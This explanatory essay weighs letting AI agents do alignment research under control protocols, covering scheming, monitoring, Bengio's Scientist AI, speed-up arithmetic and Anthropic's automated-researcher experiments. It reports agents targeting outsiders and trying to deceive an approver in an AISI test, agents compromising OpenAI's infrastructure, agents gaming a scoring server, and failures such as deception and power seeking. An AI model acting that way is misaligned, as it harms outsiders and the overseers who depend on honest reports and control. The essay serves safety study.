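# Running autonomous alignment research agents under AI control protocols

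## What the proposal is and the terms it uses

AI companies have begun to hand parts of their safety research to AI systems. For example, before releasing a new model, a company might ask a second AI system to test whether the model deceives its users. The second system writes conversations in which a lie would be convenient, runs the new model through them and reads the replies. It replaces the conversations that reveal nothing useful with better ones, then reports that the new model looks honest.

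Before the work starts, the company's staff must decide what the testing system may do without asking, such as running code, using computing time or querying the new model directly. Once they receive the report, they must decide whether to believe it. The tests may have been too easy, or the system may have misread the replies. The system may also have slanted the report to get the new model released, though few people would suspect this first.

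AI agents already do work of this sort. Anthropic (2025), the company behind the Claude models, has released Petri, a tool in which AI agents probe other models for bad behaviour. Anthropic ran it on 14 leading models, starting from 111 written instructions, and found misbehaviour that included deception. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that another agent, which the company built to assess its Claude 4 models, found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models.

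The proposal is to let AI agents do safety research largely independently, under limits and monitoring meant to work even if the agents cannot be trusted. Its supporters mainly argue that AI agents already help make AI more capable, and that safety research may not keep up without them.

### Alignment research, agents and oracles

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and on finding out whether they do. Alignment concerns a system's aims, not its skill. As the AI news site Transformer points out in *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an aligned system could try to do as it was told and be too stupid to succeed.

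*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides alignment work into three types: empirical research (designing and running experiments), conceptual research (working out what to aim for and how to measure it) and direct work on making a particular system more aligned. In the deception case, running the conversations is empirical, while deciding whether a flattering half-truth counts as deception is conceptual. Designing the test is also conceptual under this division. Training the model not to lie would be direct work. Cotton-Barratt expects AI to take over empirical research most easily, since it needs much the same skills as research on AI capabilities. Conceptual work is harder to automate because nobody has a reliable signal of what counts as progress.

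A research agent is an AI system that plans and carries out research itself by writing code, running experiments and acting on the results. In the experiments reported in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), for instance, copies of Claude proposed their own ideas, tested them and shared the findings with one another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) defines an AI agent more broadly, as a system that makes plans, works through many steps with uncertain outcomes, and affects its surroundings with little or no human oversight. These copies fit that definition too. The same model can be an agent in one setting and not in another. A chatbot that suggests an experiment is not a research agent, but it becomes one if a company gives it a computer, a budget and permission to run the experiment.

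The cautious alternative is an oracle-style restriction, a rule that an AI may only answer questions or make proposals, while people carry out every action. ("Oracle" is an old name in the field for an AI that only answers questions.) The testing system could still draft the conversations and the code, but in every round an employee would have to read the code, run it, bring back the replies and ask what to try next. The attraction is that nothing happens in the world unless a person does it. The rule does much less for the other decision, because a wrong answer about the new model's honesty misleads people just as much when an employee ran the test.

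Scheming, the worst case, means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. This definition comes from *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute. It excludes isolated misconduct such as reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the measure to get a high score instead of doing the intended task. It is also broader than some older definitions, which cover only an AI that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. A testing agent is scheming if it hides a lie because it wants the new model released, but not if it overlooks the lie or cuts a corner to finish the job. A scheming agent could also hold back effort or sabotage the research.

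### Control protocols

A control protocol is a set of limits, monitoring and human review meant to keep an AI's work safe even if the AI is working against its developers. The limits are mostly permissions that give the agent only the access its task requires. Monitoring means that people, or other AI systems working for them, watch what the agent does and can stop it. Human review means that people check the work before anything important depends on it. The protocol's designers assume that the agent may be scheming, and ask whether the protocol would still prevent serious harm or catch it in time. The Singapore Consensus treats this as a separate research problem, harder than ordinary monitoring because the system under control may try to undermine the controls. It also notes a weakness in that developers increasingly use AI overseers whose alignment nobody has verified.

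The other approach is to rely on the agent's good motives. Developers train the agent as well as they can, test it, and let it work if they conclude that it means no harm. This saves time and money if they are right, but little would stop the agent from causing harm if they are wrong. A control protocol is meant to work even when developers have misjudged the agent's motives, so its strength depends on the limits and the reviewers.

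A developer can rely on both a model's motives and control, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the two separately. On motives, the company claims that severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown is "very unlikely". On control, it considers what would happen if a model were misaligned after all. If the misalignment is known, or appears only in certain contexts, Anthropic rates catastrophic harm as "likely to be mitigated". If it is pervasive and unknown, the rating drops to "somewhat likely". Anthropic therefore has least confidence in its safeguards in the situation control protocols are meant for, and relies more heavily on motives there.

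Research also differs from most other work an agent might do under control, because people believe its results and act on them. A false conclusion can therefore cause harm even if the agent respects every limit. Permissions can block an agent from copying files it should not have, but they cannot ensure that its conclusions are true. This is why a protocol for alignment research relies so heavily on review.

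### From a minimum viable product to an automated researcher

The idea of giving alignment research to AI is older than agents that could do much of it. In 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed that the field aim for a "minimum viable product" for alignment, borrowing the start-up term for the simplest version of a product that does its job. This would be an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. People would need to recognise a good solution rather than solve the whole problem themselves, and Leike thought recognising one was easier than coming up with it. He also thought such a system could be very helpful without access to the real world or the open internet, which made it closer to an oracle than to today's agents.

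A year later, in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, announced a team whose goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured to date and set a four-year deadline for solving the core technical problem. The team would first develop a way to train AI on tasks that people find hard to judge, using other AI systems to help with the judging. It would then search the resulting model's behaviour and internals for problems. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods could detect the misalignment. Once the automated researcher had passed these tests, OpenAI would run it at very large scale and use it to align superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

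The team collapsed well before the four years were up. Leike now leads alignment science at Anthropic and still favours the same intermediate goal. Transformer reports that he considers it a "much easier" challenge to build a trustworthy researcher about as good as the human ones, though he did not suggest to the outlet that anyone can yet align systems smarter than people.

The most careful argument for putting this goal first is a 2025 essay by Joe Carlsmith, now a researcher at Anthropic, from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He adopts Leike's term "alignment MVP" and defines it as AI labour that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He then compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence, one where people do all the research and one where they build the alignment MVP first and do the rest with its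 help.

An aligned superintelligence could safely do alignment research at the top level, so it would count as an alignment MVP, and weaker systems plausibly would too. Building an MVP is therefore no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could build an MVP first and then have its help with the rest of the work. But they might be able to build an MVP without being able to build a safe superintelligence on their own.

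Carlsmith needs a stronger claim than "no harder" to show that the detour is worth making. Building a machine to do a job makes sense when the job is hard to do alone, the machine would help a lot, and the machine is significantly easier to build than the job is to do. His example of a job where it doesn't make sense is folding one's laundry. He thinks alignment plausibly meets the conditions, but grants that people can dispute how much easier the MVP is. He expects superintelligent abilities to bring distinctive problems, so he doubts that almost all the difficulty of aligning a superintelligence already lies in safely automating top-level alignment research. He also concedes that, on the argument so far, an MVP that merely matched the best people would provide only a speed-up.

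But speed is a large part of what he wants. If AI labour accelerates capabilities work while safety work still depends on "slow, scarce humans", he expects the humans to run out of time, unless the safety problem needs little work or developers deliberately hold capabilities back. People could still evaluate the results as they come in, stepping in only where they see a problem, while the automated research runs ahead.

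Bowkis and colleagues, who are critics of the plan, outline how it would work over several generations of AI. Developers confirm that a first agent is not scheming, then have it work alongside people on aligning its successor. The results feed into a safety assessment, which combines many studies into an overall estimate of how likely the successor is to be misaligned. If the assessment is good enough, developers deploy the successor, and it helps to assess the next system. Early on, people choose the research directions and assemble the assessment. Later the agents do more of both, until people act like a funding body judging its grantees' work.

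The chain depends on the first agent, and developers may not be able to establish that it isn't scheming. Carlsmith sees several ways to respond. The agents might not be schemers to begin with, perhaps because the work does not require an AI with long-term goals. Researchers might find ways to detect or prevent scheming. Or developers might use agents that could be scheming, but only for research that people can check robustly. He writes that doing this safely would require checks strong enough to reveal sabotage, ways to get the agents' full effort, and limits that prevent other dangerous actions, such as escaping the company's computers or manipulating its staff.

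This last option is the starkest case of a controlled agent. Carlsmith thinks it should scare people, and that developers heading towards it should first look for a different plan. He thinks anyone who does use it should treat it as temporary, a way to get enough research done to rule out scheming afterwards. He is more hopeful about it for empirical work than for conceptual work, because experiments give people more to check.

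### The argument in four premises

The case for running research agents under control protocols comes down to four claims:

1. Safety research limited to question-answering systems will fall too far behind.
2. Agents can do useful safety research.
3. People can catch the agents' errors, and any sabotage, often enough.
4. The risk that remains is smaller than the risk of falling behind.

The claim about falling behind concerns the speed gap, the difference in pace between research that makes AI more capable and research that makes it safe. Developers share this worry. In August 2026, Anthropic said it was automating alignment work because safety research needs to "keep pace". Some gap may exist whatever tools safety researchers use, so the premise holds only if an oracle-style restriction makes the gap considerably wider.

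"Useful" in the second premise has to mean useful for alignment. An agent can raise a score on an honesty test without making any model more honest, so good scores support the premise only to the extent that the test measures honesty.

"Often enough" depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An agent that sends researchers after a bad idea makes them lose time and computing power, but an agent that mistakenly reports that a deceptive model is honest may lead people to deploy the model. A rate of undetected error that is tolerable in the first case would be reckless in the second, so the premise could easily hold for some research tasks and fail for others.

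The last premise depends on what developers would do otherwise, and as worded it compares controlled agents only with falling behind. Someone who thinks companies or governments could slow down capabilities work would want to compare controlled agents with a slowdown instead, and could accept the other three premises but still reject the proposal. Carlsmith favours automating alignment research, but he thinks restraint on capabilities remains extremely important even if the automation succeeds, because doing the research in a hurry during an explosion in AI abilities would be dangerous in itself.

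## How much speed is lost when AI may only answer questions

In July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) of how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge, some of the agents targeted people outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive the person whose approval it needed. That person refused, and AISI has found no evidence that the agents did any real harm.

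An oracle-style restriction, under which the system may only answer questions, would have stopped this. The system could still have suggested the deception, but one of AISI's staff would have had to carry it out. The restriction would have worked without anyone knowing beforehand whether the system was scheming or how it would behave with an internet connection. That is its main benefit, and it matters a lot while developers cannot verify an agent's motives.

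The incident is weaker evidence for letting AI only answer questions than it first appears. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse, and it had not built any live monitoring. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think the task had no permitted solution. AISI's remedy is to tighten internet access and add live monitoring. This is roughly what a control protocol would require, and it is much less restrictive than allowing only answers.

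Limiting the AI to answering questions also does nothing to improve its answers, so an honesty test it designs badly will mislead people even when an employee runs it. Staff who run the AI's code without reading it give it many of an agent's powers, only more slowly, while reading every line takes up much of the time they hoped to save.

### A system that only predicts

The most developed case for restriction comes from Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit working on safer AI designs. Bengio wants to change how developers train AI so that people can both trust its answers and be safe from any harm it might do.

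Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world instead of pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with an explicit measure of its uncertainty. One use they foresee is research on how to build smarter AI safely. They oppose giving this alignment research to agents, which they call "particularly dangerous."

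Science needs experiments, and an AI that may only answer questions can't run them. If two things are correlated, either one may cause the other, or something else may cause both, and often the only way to find out is to change one of them and watch what happens. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system can design experiments from its predictions alone. For instance, it could work out which experiment would best tell two theories apart, and people could then run it. This is a fair answer to whether a Scientist AI could do science, but research would be slower because people would still have to run the experiments.

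In July 2026 LawZero followed the proposal with a formal safety case, an argument that a system is acceptably safe under stated assumptions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) analyses the part that answers questions, called the Predictor. Given a context x and a statement y, the Predictor returns Q(y | x), its estimate of how likely y is to be true. Training pushes this estimate towards the Bayesian posterior, the probability an ideal reasoner would reach by updating its prior beliefs on all the data. The Predictor can also return the intermediate statements it relied on, like a proof sketch, which reviewers could check.

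The Predictor's training would differ from ordinary practice in two ways. First, developers would label most text as something that somebody claimed, not as fact. If a robot in a novel begs not to be switched off, the Predictor has to explain why an author would write that, whereas an ordinary language model learns to produce such pleas. Second, training would never reward the Predictor for what happens after people receive its answers, a condition that Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. Companies train today's chatbots partly on whether people like the replies, which can teach a model to flatter or manipulate people.

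A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates the idea behind the proof. Suppose a catastrophe would require 20 answers to be wrong in the same direction, and each has a one in ten chance of being wrong that way by accident. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 answers are wrong that way is 1 in 10²⁰. If the system had a hidden goal, the errors would no longer be independent, because it would have a reason to make them all together. Consequence-invariant training should leave it without such a reason.

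According to the theorem, if dangerous Predictors are very rare among those that training might produce, and nothing in the training steers towards them, then training is very unlikely to end on one. As a further safeguard, the system would withhold an answer if it predicted that giving it, rather than staying silent, would raise the odds of harm by more than a set amount.

The proof holds only if its assumptions do, and LawZero proposes to test them by experiment. Dangerous Predictors must be rare to begin with, no information about consequences may leak into the training, and nobody may have picked the data to mislead. The harm must also require many coordinated errors, so the proof does not cover a disaster that one bad answer could cause. Bengio and colleagues set out what the labelling step must achieve but do not yet offer a finished algorithm for it. This may be the most serious gap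 in practice, since the whole design depends on separating what people have claimed from what is true.

LawZero's plain-language summary, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), excludes three further things from the argument: deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, and larger agents built on top of the Predictor. Honest mistakes matter a great deal in alignment research because a Scientist AI with no hidden goal could still tell a company that a deceptive model is honest.

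Critics also think that Scientist AI may come too late. When Rob Wiblin interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026, LawZero had raised about $35 million, and a Scientist AI on the scale of the leading models would cost billions. Bengio replied that even a 1% chance of everyone dying is unacceptable, so the idea is worth trying even with no guarantee that it will work in time. He also expects an early version to be useful for checking other companies' agents long before anyone builds a full-scale one, and thinks developers could reuse most of their existing methods and data.

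That is a good argument for funding Scientist AI, but a much weaker one for making safety researchers do without agents until it exists. In the meantime, an answers-only rule would apply to ordinary models, whose answers come with none of the guarantees that LawZero hopes to provide. Bengio himself plans to go beyond answers. He told Wiblin that LawZero's next step after the early version is an agent built on the same principles, because agents are in demand.

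His most urgent request is that companies not use an untrusted AI to design the next generation of AI. Supporters of automated alignment research cannot easily claim an exemption, because an agent that works out how to train its successor's values is helping to design that successor.

### What the restriction costs

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives a rough way to calculate the loss. The idea is that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as the rest of the job allows. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, then

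speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where 1 − p is the share that AI does not speed up at all.

Suppose a safety project would take people 100 hours, and AI does its part of the work ten times faster than they would. All the numbers in this example are invented. Under an oracle-style restriction, AI can help with 40 of the hours, mostly by proposing ideas and drafting code. Those 40 hours shrink to 4 and the other 60 stay the same, so the project takes 64 hours, which is 1.6 times as fast. An agent can also run the experiments, fix whatever breaks and choose what to try next, so it takes on 90 of the hours. Those shrink to 9, and with the remaining 10 the project takes 19 hours, which is 5.3 times as fast.

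A control protocol then adds human review. If people spend 15 hours checking the agent's work, the total rises to 34 hours and the speed-up over the original 100 hours falls to 2.9. Review now takes up nearly half of the project because the agent has made the rest of the work so much shorter.

Suppose also that capabilities researchers use agents without this review. In a year they do work that would once have taken 5.3 years. Safety researchers with an oracle do 1.6 years' worth, so capabilities research moves 3.4 times as fast as safety research. If the safety researchers instead use agents under control protocols, the ratio drops to 1.8.

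These results are sensitive to how fast the AI is. With the same invented shares of the work, the speed-ups come out as follows:

| How safety researchers use AI | AI is 2 times faster than people | AI is 10 times faster | AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Agents with human review | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Agents without review | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10.0 |

When AI is only twice as fast as people, an answers-only rule barely slows a team under AI control protocols. The slowdown grows as AI gets faster, because people still have to do the same 60 hours of work themselves. Even an infinitely fast oracle could not get the project below 60 hours. A company could therefore adopt the rule when it has little effect on speed and find a year or two later that the same rule slows its work considerably.

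The same arithmetic shows how much review a protocol can afford. Agents under control are faster than an oracle only if

r < (p_agent − p_oracle) × (1 − 1/s)

where r is the time spent on review, as a share of the original project. The right-hand side is the extra time that agents save. In the example it is (0.9 − 0.4) × 0.9 = 0.45, so people could spend up to 45 hours on review before the oracle became just as quick. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because the oracle's answers need checking too and the example allows no time for that.

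Amdahl's law treats a project as a fixed list of tasks done one after another, but researchers with agents can run many tasks at once and may try experiments they would not have bothered with before. The law also measures only speed, which doesn't help a safety team that reaches the wrong answer.

### How fast capabilities research is going now

The size of the gap depends on how much agents speed up capabilities research. AI companies have published a lot about how much work their agents do, but much less about how much sooner the research gets finished.

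The most direct measurement is in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's safety report on a model it released in October. The company found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the details. The company surveyed 12 senior staff and tracked an index of its models' abilities built from 92 tests. AI wrote more than 75% of its production code, but agents handled only 11.9% of code changes entirely by themselves in September, up from 7.5% in April. People remained central to choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training had gone wrong.

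A rough calculation suggests how AI could write most of the code yet speed up research so little. If those 11.9% of code changes took 11.9% of all research time, and agents made them instantly, research would go 1.14 times as fast. This is only an illustration, because the share of code changes may differ from the share of research time, and AI also helps with the other 88%.

However, "no significant acceleration" is a weaker finding than no acceleration. Since April the index had risen by 0.118 points a month, against 0.091 before. That is about 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant, so a smaller acceleration could easily go undetected. Some tasks have certainly sped up a lot. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* describes a complex code migration at Google that agents and developers finished six times faster than a year earlier.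 If work like this took up a fifth of researchers' time (another invented figure), research as a whole would go 1.2 times as fast, and the index might well not show it.

Google's leaders give different impressions. They speak of recursive self-improvement, or RSI, in which AI helps to build better AI. In October the co-founder Sergey Brin said that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", as Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* recounts. Later that month Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, put the company "pretty far from the end state of RSI", in an interview covered in Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*

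In remarks to the Financial Times at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, head of Google DeepMind since August, credited self-improvement for the faster pace of model development (Mint, *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*). He gave no figure for the size of the effect, as unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) noted. Something may have changed since the October measurement, as Google released another model, Gemini 4 Neon, in mid-November. Or Kavukcuoglu may have been describing much the same facts more generously, because AI can contribute to every new model without making the models arrive measurably sooner. Until Google DeepMind publishes a newer measurement, the October one deserves more weight than his remarks.

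Anthropic's numbers look far larger. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production systems, according to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*, and engineers were merging about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a survey of 130 employees, the typical respondent guessed that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would have without it. Anthropic thinks these figures probably overstate the gain. Progress does not rise in proportion to the amount of code, and the survey relied on employees' estimates of their own output.

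OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) is the most detailed account. By mid-August, the company's research agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures running time, so it does not mean each researcher has gained the equivalent of three colleagues. OpenAI also announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

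The intern still needs a lot of supervision. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown greatly, so the record can't be attributed to the agents alone. OpenAI expects the overall pace of its research to lag behind all these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time.

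OpenAI's account also contains rare evidence of how much safeguards slow capabilities research. In July the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it limited a powerful model called Astra to more secure environments, and the computing power going to models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models, so the restrictions largely moved the research elsewhere instead of reducing it.

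Capabilities researchers evidently have to supervise their agents too, so the 5.3 in the example is too high for them. If they spent as much of their time on review as safety researchers do, and the agents were equally useful to both, the gap between the two groups would disappear. They probably need to spend less, for reasons given below.

None of these companies' figures is the overall speed-up used in Amdahl's law. They fit best with the view that capabilities research is near the left-hand column of the table, where AI helps modestly. If so, a safety team that used AI only to answer questions would not lose much speed today, and the claim that it would fall too far behind is largely a forecast.

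Many people close to the work share this forecast. In October, Hindustan Times reported that most of the researchers the firm Gladstone AI interviewed at leading companies expected recursive self-improvement within three to 12 months. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher, as distinct from an automated intern, by March 2028. These people may be wrong, and some have products to sell. But a safety team that waited for the gap to open before trying agents would then have to learn to supervise them in a hurry.

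### Why agents may not close the gap

Even with the best agents available, safety research might still fall behind, because success in capabilities research is easier to measure. A developer can see whether a new model scores higher on a test and, eventually, whether it earns more money, but people have to rely on their own judgement, which may be faulty, to decide whether the model is aligned. Failure is also less serious in capabilities research. A company can repeat a failed training run, but it may get no second chance after deploying a powerful misaligned model. For both reasons, a safety team needs to review its agents' work more thoroughly than a capabilities team does, however good the agents become.

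Carlsmith, who argues for automating alignment research, agrees that capabilities research may well be inherently easier to automate, and he worries that the least cautious developers will push ahead regardless. But he thinks alignment research is at a disadvantage mainly in its conceptual work. He thinks much of the rest resembles biology or physics, where people can test claims by experiment and have a decent record of judging the results. Companies will want AI that is good at such sciences, so they have a commercial reason to work out how to evaluate it.

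If he is right, agents would help safety researchers keep up in empirical work while conceptual work fell behind. Restricting AI to answering questions would still make matters worse, so the premise holds. But agents alone are unlikely to bring safety research level with capabilities research, which is one reason some people would rather slow capabilities research down.

A different objection is that judgement, not running experiments, limits how fast research can go. Agents that produce results faster than people can assess them only add to the backlog. OpenAI reports that people still set its priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) raises a similar problem for science in general, where the biggest question is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

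This could reverse the earlier calculation. Suppose agents can take on only 50 of the project's 100 hours instead of 90, because so much of the rest requires judgement. Those 50 hours shrink to 5, people still do the other 50, and review adds 15, for a total of 70 hours, six more than with the oracle. Under these numbers, which are again invented, a safety team would be better off with the restriction even if it cared only about speed.

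A shortage of computing power has a similar but smaller effect. Pichai told Big Technology that everyone in the industry is short of it. If 30 of the 100 hours are spent waiting for computers, an agent can speed up at most the other 70. The project then takes 52 hours with agents and review, against 64 with the oracle, a much smaller difference than before.

AI may well get better at judgement, and agents could then take over more of the work. Better judgement would also improve an AI that only answers questions, since a researcher can ask it which of ten experiments is worth running and it needs no permissions to reply. It would therefore help a team restricted to such an AI almost as much as an unrestricted one, at least where projects consist of a few large decisions with long experiments between them.

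Restricting AI to answering questions most slows work with many small steps that each depend on the result of the last, such as testing a model for deception over hundreds of conversations.

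## What autonomous agents have achieved in alignment research

Anthropic has run two large experiments on whether agents can do useful safety research, publishing one in April 2026 and the other in August. In both, agents spent days inventing training methods, trying them out and building on whatever worked, with very little help from people, and they outscored the human researchers Anthropic compared them with. The agents did badly on two tests by outside groups, where the standards for success were higher or vaguer.

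### A strong student and a weak teacher

The April experiment was about weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a capable model using only guidance from a less capable one. People will face the same problem if they ever have to train AI systems that know more than they do. In the experiment, a small model stood in for the people and a larger one for the superhuman AI. Ideally, the larger model learns what the guidance is meant to teach without learning the mistakes in it.

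Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two open models from the Qwen family, a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. On the main task, a model reads two replies to the same message and predicts which one people preferred. The teacher labels a set of examples, getting some of them wrong, and the student trains on those labels. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

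PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student would get if it had trained on the correct answers. Suppose the teacher picks the preferred reply 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that gets 65% right has recovered a quarter of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling, so its PGR is 0.25. At 79%, its PGR would be 0.95.

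Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had its own isolated workspace, a forum for sharing findings with the others, and access to a server that returned a PGR for any set of predictions. After five days, they had reached a PGR of 0.97. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

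People still gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data, and this mattered. Without it, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and, as Anthropic reports, their best score was a little under three times the human one. More detailed instructions, such as a fixed workflow, made the agents do worse. Agents without a fixed workflow tended to test an idea with a quick, small experiment before committing to a full training run. An oracle-style restriction would slow down this kind of experimentation.

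The gap between the agents' 0.97 and the two researchers' 0.23 exaggerates the agents' advantage over people. The researchers were tuning existing methods rather than trying to invent new ones, and they could have worked at most 336 hours between them in a week. The agents could also ask for a score as often as they liked, so part of their final result probably comes from fitting the test. A few gamed the scoring, and Anthropic disqualified those entries. Still, the gap is so large that extra hours and unlimited scoring probably don't explain all of it.

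### How one of the discovered methods works

One of the agents' better methods, which Wen and colleagues label "EM Posterior", reached a PGR of 0.78. It treats the teacher and the untrained student as two unreliable sources of evidence.

1. Before any training, ask the student which reply is better. Do this in several wordings and with the replies in both orders, and record how strongly the student leans each time.
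2. Estimate how reliable the teacher is on each pair. The estimate depends on how confident the teacher is, which way the student leans, how steady that lean is across wordings, and whether the two models agree. This step uses no correct answers. It looks for the error rates that would make the teacher's actual labels most probable.
3. Combine the two opinions with Bayes' rule, so that each pair gets a probability instead of a flat verdict.
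4. Train the student on those probabilities.
5. The trained student is now a better second witness, so use its predictions to estimate the teacher's reliability again, and repeat. The method runs two rounds of this.

The third step does most of the work. Suppose the teacher prefers reply A, but the student gave A only a 30% chance of being the better one. Suppose also that on pairs like this the teacher is reliable, choosing A 90% of the time when A is better and 10% of the time when B is. (All these figures are invented.) The probability that A is better is then

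(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.79

and the teacher's label more or less stands. If the teacher is barely better than guessing, with 60% and 50% in place of 90% and 10%, the answer drops to 0.34, and the student learns that B is probably better.

These methods would all be familiar to a statistician. Wen and colleagues found most of the agents' ideas simple and intuitive and a few alien, and several ideas succeeded in directions the team had expected to fail. Understanding and checking the methods also took the team far less time than coming up with them would have. This gives some support to Leike's earlier hypothesis that recognising a good solution is easier than finding one, at least for simple methods like these.

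### Whether the methods work elsewhere

To test whether the methods worked beyond the data where the agents found them, Wen and colleagues tried two of them on new tasks, in which the models had to judge whether solutions to mathematics and coding problems were correct. The researchers could adjust the settings but not the methods. The better method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter about double the score of the human-tuned methods. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's initial guesses, which were much poorer for code.

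The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. The best configuration gained 0.5 points on a held-out test (one kept back until the method is finished), which was within the noise. Anthropic's public summary describes this as a trial of the agents' most effective method, but the technical account identifies the method as EM Posterior. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the method that reached 0.97.

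The arithmetic above helps to explain the failure. If the student starts out at 50-50, Bayes' rule can never overturn a label from a teacher that is better than chance. Sonnet 4's initial leanings on the production data were very weak, so the method could correct few of the teacher's errors. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited those leanings too crudely, by making the model answer with a single letter. They also warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with, which could also explain the failure. One failed trial can't tell us which explanation is correct.

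A deeper limitation is that calculating a PGR requires knowing the right answers, which people supervising a superhuman AI wouldn't. They would have to let agents develop a method on problems with known answers and then trust it on problems without, and the mixed results on code are a reason to be careful. Anthropic hopes that a sufficiently general method could be used to train agents for tasks where success is hard to verify, which would make this experiment a first step towards automating the rest of alignment research. But it acknowledges choosing a problem "unusually well-suited to automation".

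### Ten known failures

The August experiment, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), dealt with misbehaviour more directly. It addressed ten types of failure, each in a small open model that was noticeably prone to it. An earlier agent, described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), reduced sycophancy, political bias and some kinds of jailbreak by giving models extra training.

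Four agents first surveyed the literature on a failure. Five more, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on it in parallel, each repeating the same steps. The agent read the survey and a leaderboard of results so far, searched the web, and ranked a few candidate methods. It wrote a short paper describing its top choice before testing it. Once another AI system had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single GPU. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent posted the result for the other agents. A run lasted up to 48 hours, and the agents proposed 1,601 methods in all. They were not allowed to train the model to imitate a stronger one, so any improvement had to come from the method itself.

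For each failure the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks, or standard tests. On a single benchmark, the share of the gap that a method closes is

closed = (trained score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score)

where 1 is a perfect score. The overall result is the geometric mean of these shares, so with three benchmarks one multiplies the three shares together and takes the cube root.

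Because agents are scored by the geometric mean across benchmarks, they can't do well just by making large gains on the easiest ones. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two honesty benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero. If it closed 10% on the third, its ordinary average would be 63% and its geometric mean 43%, which is lower than the 50% for a method that closes half the gap on all three. In the sycophancy run, the winning method closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another but scored only 26% overall, so it must have done worse on something else.

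The best results for each failure appear in the paper's original version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Under pressure, states things it privately knows to be false | 82% |
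| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain a needless advantage | 41% |
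| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
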